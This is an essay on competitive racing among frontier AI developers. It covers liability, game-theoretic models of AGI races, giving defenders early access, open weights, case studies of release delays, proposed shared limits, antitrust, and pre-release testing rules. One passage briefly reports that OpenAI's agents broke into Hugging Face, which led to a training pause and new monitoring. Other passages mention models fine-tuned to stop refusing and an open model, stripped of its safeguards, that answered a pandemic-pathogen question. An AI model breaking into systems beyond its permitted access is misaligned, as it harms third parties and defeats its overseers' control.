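As the example showed, liability set at the right level for a monopolist does not stop two competitors from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest between rivals. Ordinary liability addresses the harm to others but not the contest.

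A court or legislature could set liability higher to offset the contest as well. In the first example, liability above $52 million makes it unprofitable to release while a rival waits, and liability above $64 million makes waiting best whatever the rival does. Even $64 million is less than half of the $135 million of harm. The extra liability does no damage if the test is perfect, because nobody releases an unsafe product after testing, but it could keep worthwhile products off the market if the test is imperfect.

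*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a contest in which a product's quality improves the longer a firm develops it. In this model, competing firms release earlier than would be best for society, and a tax on the harm they cause only partly corrects this. Compulsory delays can backfire because firms rush to announce their products, whose quality is fixed before the waiting period begins. Minimum quality standards work better in the model if the government can measure quality.

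### More competitors and shared catastrophes

Developers also choose how much to spend on making a product safe in the first place. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of finishing first but increases the risk of a catastrophe.

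Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Each firm has a smaller chance of winning, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

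More money or computing power always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A rule that only limits computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

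In this analysis, a firm also has a selfish reason to commit itself to caution. If it can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they have less need to hurry and will slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment must be credible, which is difficult for a developer that only promises to keep its weights private, because it could publish them in an afternoon and nobody could reverse the publication. A contract with large penalties or a binding law would be more convincing. According to the Harris School of Public Policy account, firms may support regulation for this reason, since common rules let them slow down together.

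*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the argument about shared disasters more starkly. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the first developer to deploy AGI gains $100 billion and the other gains nothing. Whichever developer goes first, deployment carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them $2 trillion. Going first means an expected loss of $100 billion, but waiting means an expected loss of $200 billion if the rival will deploy anyway. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe makes both choices $200 billion worse, so going first is still better by $100 billion.

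A loss that falls equally on everyone does not affect the decision, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Liability can affect it because only the developer that deployed the system has to pay. Sharing the winner's gains would also help, because a developer would lose less by coming second. Tan argues that liability would deter developers even though no court could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed the legal system. A developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough for a court to punish, and the same flaw could cause both small and enormous disasters. This argument resembles Weil's case for charging developers for near misses, and it is weaker if the most dangerous flaws show no earlier warning signs.

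The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption and models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can do better by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, much as in the fear-of-missing-out case.

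Fudenberg and Koh's result is a serious objection to the idea that competition always prevents restraint, but it requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. They find that restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new abilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their analysis also fits irreversible releases better than releases that firms can fully withdraw, because once abilities have moved ahead of safety knowledge, the risk continues even if both firms pause.

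These studies of AGI are less informative about ordinary releases. Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, but several AI developers now have large businesses. A company that releases a better programming model a month late may lose some customers and still stay in business. The argument that racing is unavoidable is stronger for a decisive technology than for most of the models a regulator will have to judge.

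### Giving defenders a head start

Developers need not choose between releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, examine the option of giving a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in its Project Glasswing. They analyse a contest over software vulnerabilities in weekly rounds:

1. The developer chooses how many weeks to keep the new model from attackers. Defenders get it immediately unless the developer withholds it from everyone.
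2. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and distribute it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it.
3. The attacker has to find the same flaw and write a working attack, or can study the defender's fix to work out what it repaired.
4. Each step succeeds with a certain probability per week, which depends on the AI model that side is using.
5. The developer picks the delay that gives the best result for defenders after subtracting a cost for each week of delay.

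Releasing a model to both sides at once can help attackers because defenders have more tasks to complete. By the paper's figures, a defender using Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks on average to find a flaw and distribute a fix, while an attacker using the same model needs about 7 weeks to prepare an attack. An attacker limited to the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the average defender finishes first if defenders get early access to Mythos Preview.

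With two flaws to fix, Landolt and colleagues put defenders' best head start at 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, about a quarter of the 13.22 units they lose under a public release. One unit is the damage from a week-long attack on one completely unprotected flaw. Withholding the model from both sides does not give defenders this advantage, because neither side gets better tools.

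The exact figures are weak evidence. Landolt and colleagues obtained the weekly success rates from five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The estimates drew on published tests of hacking and programming, but because they all came from one AI model, they are hardly independent. The weekly cost of delay is also an assumption, and the best head start falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. The general conclusion that some head start is best is better supported. It held in 80% to 95% of simulations for each new model the researchers considered when they varied the success rates within the range of the estimates.

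Landolt and colleagues leave competition from rival laboratories to future work. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, which suggests that a 168-day head start might just be possible. But if a rival published an equivalent model after 37 days, attackers would get the ability more than four months before the head start was due to end. The developer would have to quickly give more defenders access or accept a much smaller benefit.

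The developer in this analysis also cares directly about the defenders' losses. A real company may care mainly about its own revenue and choose a shorter delay than would be best for the public. Liability for later attacks could make it care more about defenders' losses, if victims could trace the attacks to its model. Giving defenders a head start is still one of the few precautions compatible with eventual open release.

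### Whether open models speed up the race

Open models change the competition even for developers that keep their weights private. They can reduce the reward for being first, but they can also bring in more competitors and put more pressure on existing companies to keep improving.

The argument that free models slow the race starts with the prices developers can charge. Suppose a customer values a closed model at $100 a month and the best free model at $70. The closed model's developer can charge at most $30. A new version worth $150 would raise that to $80, so the upgrade is worth $50 a month per customer. If a free model worth $120 appears, the developer can no longer charge for the old version and can charge only $30 for the new one. The upgrade is then worth $30 instead of $50, so the developer has less reason to invest in it.

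But the same numbers can also support the opposite view if the company needs $20 per customer to cover its costs. Before the better free model arrived, the company could have survived on its old product while taking its time over the next one. Now it has to upgrade or go out of business. An open model can therefore make racing less profitable while putting more pressure on a cautious company to race.

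Choi and colleagues expect support for open-weight models to weaken first-mover advantages by making alternatives cheaper. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. A company that builds an app learns how to get good results from a particular AI model, which makes it reluctant to switch. When the model's developer publishes tools and technical information, the company can reuse some of its work with a competitor's model. In the first two-developer example, the race would stop if openness reduced the first mover's share from 80% to 55%.

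A government cannot safely assume that more openness always has this effect. Xu and colleagues find that a developer may charge a low fee at first so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. If the law requires full openness, the developer may raise its fee instead because it expects to lose those customers anyway. Customers then adapt and use the model less, at least initially. The analysis concerns prices, not safety, but it shows how a rule intended to weaken a leading company can have unexpected results.

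Publishing weights can be a way to compete for a lasting lead. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from data on Hugging Face models that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. They infer that developers are mainly investing in the future, because outsiders adapt the model, the developer learns from their work, and the next version attracts more users. Their estimates are preliminary and cover a short period. If they are right, the hope of a lasting lead could make a developer rush to publish weights, just as it makes another rush to launch an app.

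*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that a company with a large lead over the best open alternative has more reason to keep its model closed. This suggests that open releases will come mostly from developers that are behind or only slightly ahead. Their releases reduce the leaders' advantage and give other companies a good starting point, which may increase the number of competitors. In the analysis by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more firms makes the race more dangerous.

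Open models could also make AI products more alike, since many companies adapt the same weights and may inherit the same flaws. In the two-firm analysis, greater similarity encourages racing. But if each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, going from unrelated to perfectly correlated safety between the two products raises the value of a head start by only a quarter. Reducing the first mover's share from 80% to 65% halves that value. For two established companies, losing customer lock-in would therefore probably matter more than the increased similarity.

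Open models are more likely to speed up a race between governments than one between companies. If a government has given up on catching the leaders, a published model might bring its researchers within reach of them, and the government may then invest more. It will also worry less than a company about free alternatives reducing its profits.

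## What developers have done when rivals could release first

On at least four occasions since 2019, OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model or paused training while others were working on similar systems. These cases refute the strongest version of the sceptics' premise, that no developer can delay when rivals might release first. But most of the delays were short, and each has a plausible explanation other than safety.

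| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Weights of the largest version | 264 days | Fake news, spam and other misuse | Two researchers published a replica after 189 days |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights | About three weeks past the planned date | More safety tests | Moonshot published Kimi K2 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Public access | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Skill at hacking | OpenAI had a model that worried Washington by 1 July |
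| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Training of new models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A security breach and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Anthropic said it did not need to slow down |

### GPT-2 and gpt-oss

GPT-2 was an early text generator in four sizes. OpenAI published the smallest in February 2019 and the others in May, August and November, watching for misuse in between. In August, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding, using computing that cost about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student who had built his own version, decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others.

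OpenAI waited another 75 days after Gokaslan and Cohen released their replica, so the rival release did not force it to publish immediately. But GPT-2 was not a commercial product, and OpenAI lost little by waiting. The delay can't have protected the public much, since anyone could download the replica. Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and the refusal to publish brought the company attention. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared flood of fake text did not follow, which suggests that the critics were largely right about this model.

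OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, moved the release from June to later in the summer, saying that the researchers had found something unexpected. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, Altman postponed the release again for more safety tests and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 the same day. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

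The tests were unusually thorough for an open release. To simulate a well-funded attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology problems and hacking contests. It still performed worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. But Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model, and Kimi K2 and a DeepSeek model did about as well. OpenAI's researchers accepted that the release could add to what open models could do in biology.

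Rivals' models probably affected OpenAI's standard for release more than its timing. The same test result would have looked more worrying if nobody could already download a comparable model. The June postponement apparently had nothing to do with safety, and Kimi K2 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its model before launch. OpenAI's tests show that it did serious safety work, but this work may not have taken the whole three weeks.

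### Mythos Preview and the Astra pause

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before any public release. Those fixes were a benefit of the delay, whatever Anthropic's motives.

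The public's wait ended in June with Fable 5, but Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5, so defenders kept their advantage over criminals for longer than 63 days. In the tests described earlier, GLM-5.2, from June, was still behind Mythos Preview, but by October GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. An open-weight model therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at this task between two and six months after April. The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated as best for defenders is near the top of that range.

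OpenAI was not far behind. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reported on 1 July that the US government had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic therefore gave up two months of public sales while a competitor was catching up, which is good evidence that a leading company can accept some commercial loss. But the loss may have been smaller than it looks. Approved customers paid $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was probably expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power for a general launch. The announcement also advertised the model's capabilities.

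OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026 after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring also added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI accepted the delay and the added expense without a matching promise from its main rival.

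The pause was limited in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by early September. OpenAI also had a practical reason to pause, since it had to repair its research systems before it could safely use them. A shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity, but that was after the two-week pause.

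Legal risk is a more plausible reason for the pause. The agents had entered other companies' computers, and a second break-in would have been much harder to excuse in court. If that worried OpenAI, the pause is evidence for after-the-fact enforcement, because the prospect of a later penalty would have changed what a developer did beforehand. Pressure from officials may also have contributed to delays that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two times in five weeks that the US government restricted or delayed access to leading models.

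In all four cases, the companies were in or near the lead and were in a position to wait. All four also chose to announce the delay. A developer that skips a test to beat a rival has no reason to tell anyone, so public announcements probably make delays seem more common across the industry than they are.

### How rivals' releases and prices create pressure

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. They also point to an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and to a Japanese company, Sakana, that advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. But Z.AI must have spent months developing GLM-5.2, so the order could have changed little besides the launch date and the advertising. There is no sign that Z.AI cut its testing short.

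The episode is therefore better evidence of the side effects of withdrawal than of premature release. A business that loses access to a hosted model overnight has good reason to prefer one it can run itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that, among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the share of traffic handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61%. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price, because the order came only weeks before they wrote.

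Some developers have made allowances for competitive pressure in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards required for different dangerous abilities. AINews reports that under this clause OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the industry's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework but did not mention this clause.

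Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar exception. The February 2026 version went further and dropped the company's promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now commits to delay if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also makes some measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

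The argument for such clauses is sensible, since strict filters on ChatGPT mostly inconvenience honest customers if criminals can already download an equally dangerous model. But the comparison with other developers limits OpenAI very little when a rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any filter on a hosted model is stronger than none. A single open release could therefore give every developer of hosted models a reason to weaken its safeguards. The condition about overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met, while losing customers to the rival.

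Prices also put pressure on developers to release quickly. Dean Ball argued in 2026 that developers can charge high prices for new models only briefly. If so, a delay can be expensive, depending on how rivals catch up. Suppose a model earns $10 million a week above its running costs until a cheap equivalent appears 17 weeks after the planned launch. If the rival is working independently, a three-week delay costs the developer three of those weeks, or $30 million, which is 18% of the total. If the rival has to distil the new model, its launch also slips by three weeks, so the developer still gets its full 17 weeks, but later.

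Some evidence suggests that the period of high prices is short. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set the price for everyone without winning much of the market. In October, for instance, Meta launched a closed model and published another model's weights three days later. Developers of closed models also undercut each other. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, passes on a report that OpenAI used discounts to win business from Anthropic, including the coding work of the software company Rippling.

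Customers who switch for a discount are unlikely to stay with a developer just because it released first. That makes a lasting first-mover advantage less likely, so the kind of race that Choi and colleagues describe is less likely too. Developers may still hurry for other reasons. Parekh notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might punish a single weak quarter even if the lost customers would later return.

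### The proposals for a shared limit

OpenAI suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. No such agreement followed at the time. The idea returned in July 2026, when employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to defect.

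The most specific proposal came in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means a better model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

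On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as useful because it drives progress and gives people choice, but Altman and Brockman also want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

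In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan objected to perplexity as a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stop just short of the limit and spend the money it saved on reinforcement learning.

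Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that general ability among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a limit that held perplexity fixed. Ivanov regards this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, since developers would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict, and doubts whether the result applies to closed models. A limit also would not hold a published model at a fixed level of ability, because anyone with the weights could continue the later stages of training.

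### What would make a promise to wait credible

Each developer would need to know that the others were keeping their word, but outsiders currently see mostly the models that companies choose to release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model was clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, so publishing these figures was useful even if perplexity proves to be a poor basis for a limit.

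However, the figures a company publishes about itself are not enough. An auditor could test each model on secret text, but would also need training records to check that the company had not presented a weaker model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for governments that distrust each other, would limit computing power and track chips, which are harder to hide than a file. The limits would have to be low. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in a single training run. California's SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for identifying the most advanced models.

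A developer would also have to lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. In the example where two developers raced because the first mover kept 80% of the market, a developer gained $1.4 million more by releasing alone than by waiting with its rival. If each developer deposited money with a third party and auditors had an even chance of catching a breach, the deposit would have to exceed $2.8 million. The deposit should be larger for a developer that might publish its weights, since nobody could undo the release.

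The hardest problem is who takes part. If only the leading American developers stopped, Chinese developers might reach the limit within the year and then pass it, because they are close behind, though they might take longer if they depend on distilling American models. The American leaders could promise to stop only for as long as everyone else did, but that promise would expire just when an outsider released something more dangerous. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, accepts that industry standards must eventually extend beyond national borders.

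### The antitrust question

An agreement between competitors to hold back better products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

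The carmakers were holding back a benefit to the public, whereas AI developers would be trying to prevent harm. That difference may help developers less than it should in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts are more tolerant of technical safety standards, which many industries set jointly, and usually weigh their effects on competition. An agreement on how to test models would therefore carry fairly little legal risk, but one on when to release them or how capable they may be would be much riskier.

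Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that developers could adopt individually. That is legally safer, because American antitrust law punishes agreements but not similar decisions made separately. But a company that publicly offers to wait if its competitors do may be inviting them to agree, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation alone. A developer that doesn't want to slow down can also use the legal risk as a respectable excuse.

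Government involvement would remove most of the antitrust risk. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can approve voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an exemption or impose the limit itself. Companies may legally lobby together for such a law even if it would restrict competition between them. Lehane says OpenAI wants Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory.

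## What rules applied before release can and cannot add

Withdrawal orders do not reach published copies, and the prospect of damages or fines deters only some developers. The obvious alternative is to control dangerous models before anyone publishes them. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The model could cause grave harm.
2. Nobody could reverse its release.
3. Testing can detect the danger in time.
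4. The rule binds the developers who would otherwise publish.
5. The rule costs less than the harm it prevents.

People who favour control before release usually stress that release is irreversible, and for open weights this is their best-supported premise. Irreversibility alone does not justify control, though, because publishing a novel is also irreversible and hardly anyone thinks novels should require a licence. The case for control also depends on the other premises, all of which are disputed.

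### How grave the harm is and what waiting is worth

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert would consider blocking a release only to prevent mass deaths or comparable damage to a whole society, not ordinary fraud and abuse. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, which is useful to criminals but falls well short of that threshold.

Biology is the more worrying case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. But public evidence about biology is thinner than about hacking. MacCarthy recounts in Tech Policy Press that a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, answered when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. This shows that the safeguards were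 gone, but not that the answer would have worked or that Yoon could not have found the same information in a library.

Irreversibility does not automatically justify stopping a release, even if the possible harm is grave. In their classic economic analysis, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step can be worth postponing if waiting will bring better information, even when the step looks beneficial on average.

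Suppose an open-weight model would be worth $600 million to its users over its lifetime, including $50 million in the first six months, and has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that costs $5 billion. Its expected harm is then $100 million.

| Choice | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $500 million |
| Spend six months on a perfect test, then publish if safe | $539 million |
| Wait six months, learn nothing and publish | $450 million |
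| Never publish | Nothing |

The perfect test is worth a six-month delay, but a delay that produces no new information wastes $50 million, and a permanent ban wastes ten times as much. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay publication while someone investigates, but not to forbid open release altogether unless the expected harm exceeds the benefits. The developer could recover part of the $50 million by hosting the model during the test.

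### Whether tests can find the danger

Real tests are imperfect, and open weights make testing harder. Testing the model as published reveals little about a version retrained to stop refusing, so testers have to build the worst version themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies that users can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning. That is a good reason to test both kinds of model, but it does not make the test results for a published model more reliable.

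The result also goes out of date, because people who hold the weights can keep training the model and connecting it to better software for years. A regulator would have to leave a safety margin for improvements nobody has invented yet, and developers would understandably dispute its size.

Wrongly approving a dangerous model is harder to undo than wrongly blocking a harmless one. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The regulator stops 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, and lets two dangerous models through. The developers of the 49 harmless models lose some months of use and can ask for another test, but the two dangerous models stay public for good. This favours a cautious test, although more caution would stop more harmless models.

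A regulator also needs the skill to run such tests. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking ability without relying on developers' reports. It notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Without independent testers, a regulator has to take the developer's word that a model meets the rules before release, and can punish a violation only afterwards.

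### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Suppose a test finds that a model can explain how to attack a water plant. The danger of releasing the model depends on how much it would help attackers beyond what they could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. This added risk is called the marginal risk of the release.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing how much risk open models add. An assessor identifies a specific threat, works out how large it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then looks for evidence of additional risk from open models. The assessor then considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Most of the earlier misuse studies that the paper assessed had skipped some of these steps,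 so they could not show how much risk open models added.

The hardest dispute is over the baseline against which a new model's danger is judged. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, whether open or closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this baseline keeps changing and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

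A moving baseline, which compares each new model with the previous one, can permit a large increase in danger through small steps. Suppose existing tools create a 10% chance of a certain attack each year, and every new open-weight model adds one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little, yet after ten releases the chance has doubled to 20%. A regulator that allowed at most three points above the original 10% would stop the fourth release.

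But a fixed baseline can lead to pointless prohibitions. If a foreign developer has already published an equivalent of the fourth model, blocking a domestic one barely reduces the danger. A regulator judging a single model should therefore ask how much danger its release would add to what already exists. A legislature writing a rule for every developer should instead compare the world with the rule to the world without it, where all ten releases would happen. Developers tend to prefer the single-model comparison, which is right for their own decisions but misleading when applied to the whole industry.

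The baseline should include a closed model's abilities only to the extent that an attacker can get past its provider's controls. A developer that compares its open model's raw abilities with those of closed models will therefore understate the significance of its release.

### Which developers a rule binds

Requiring tests in one country does not stop a release in another. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American rule that covered only American developers would therefore miss most of these models.

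A rule that covers most developers can still leave much of the risk in place when a single release is enough to spread a dangerous ability. Suppose eight developers could publish a dangerous model this year, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 94%. A rule that binds five of them lowers it to 66%, and a rule that binds seven lowers it to 30%. Covering the last three developers therefore provides about 70% of the reduction that a universal rule would achieve.

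Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because such weapons would endanger it too. Few countries have developers near the frontier, so global testing might mainly require an agreement between the United States and China. That is difficult, but easier than persuading every government.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through law or otherwise. Beijing must therefore have considered the release of Kimi K3 and its predecessors an acceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason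 to do so. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger measures against loss of control, which Webster reads as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance them.

Without an agreement, a government can put pressure on the services that distribute model files. CEPS proposes placing duties on repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which it describes as the one means of influence Europe has not yet used. A repository might, for example, have to see a test report before hosting a very capable model from any country. That would turn a duty on foreign developers, which Europe struggles to enforce, into a duty on companies with European customers. The duty would not cover BitTorrent or China's own repositories.

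### What the EU, China and the United States require

None of the three largest AI jurisdictions generally requires a developer to get a licence before publishing weights.

| | Main duty on an open-weight developer before release | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Limited disclosure for ordinary models; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful | Foreign developers that ignore the law |
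| China | Security assessment and filing for services offered to the Chinese public | Publishing a file is not clearly a service |
| United States | None under the federal review, which is voluntary | The review apparently leaves out open weights |

The EU AI Act exempts developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights with information about the model's design and use. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that bars commercial use does not qualify.

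The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Whatever the model's licence, the developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

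This is probably the most sensible existing rule for open weights, since it spares small projects and becomes stricter where an irreversible mistake would matter more. But the developer does not have to wait for approval, so if it misjudges the danger, the Commission can only impose fines or request a recall.

China's filing system dates from rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer that only published weights might not have to file, though most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots. The assessment largely covers illegal and politically forbidden content. It checks whether the service refuses questions it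 should refuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals.

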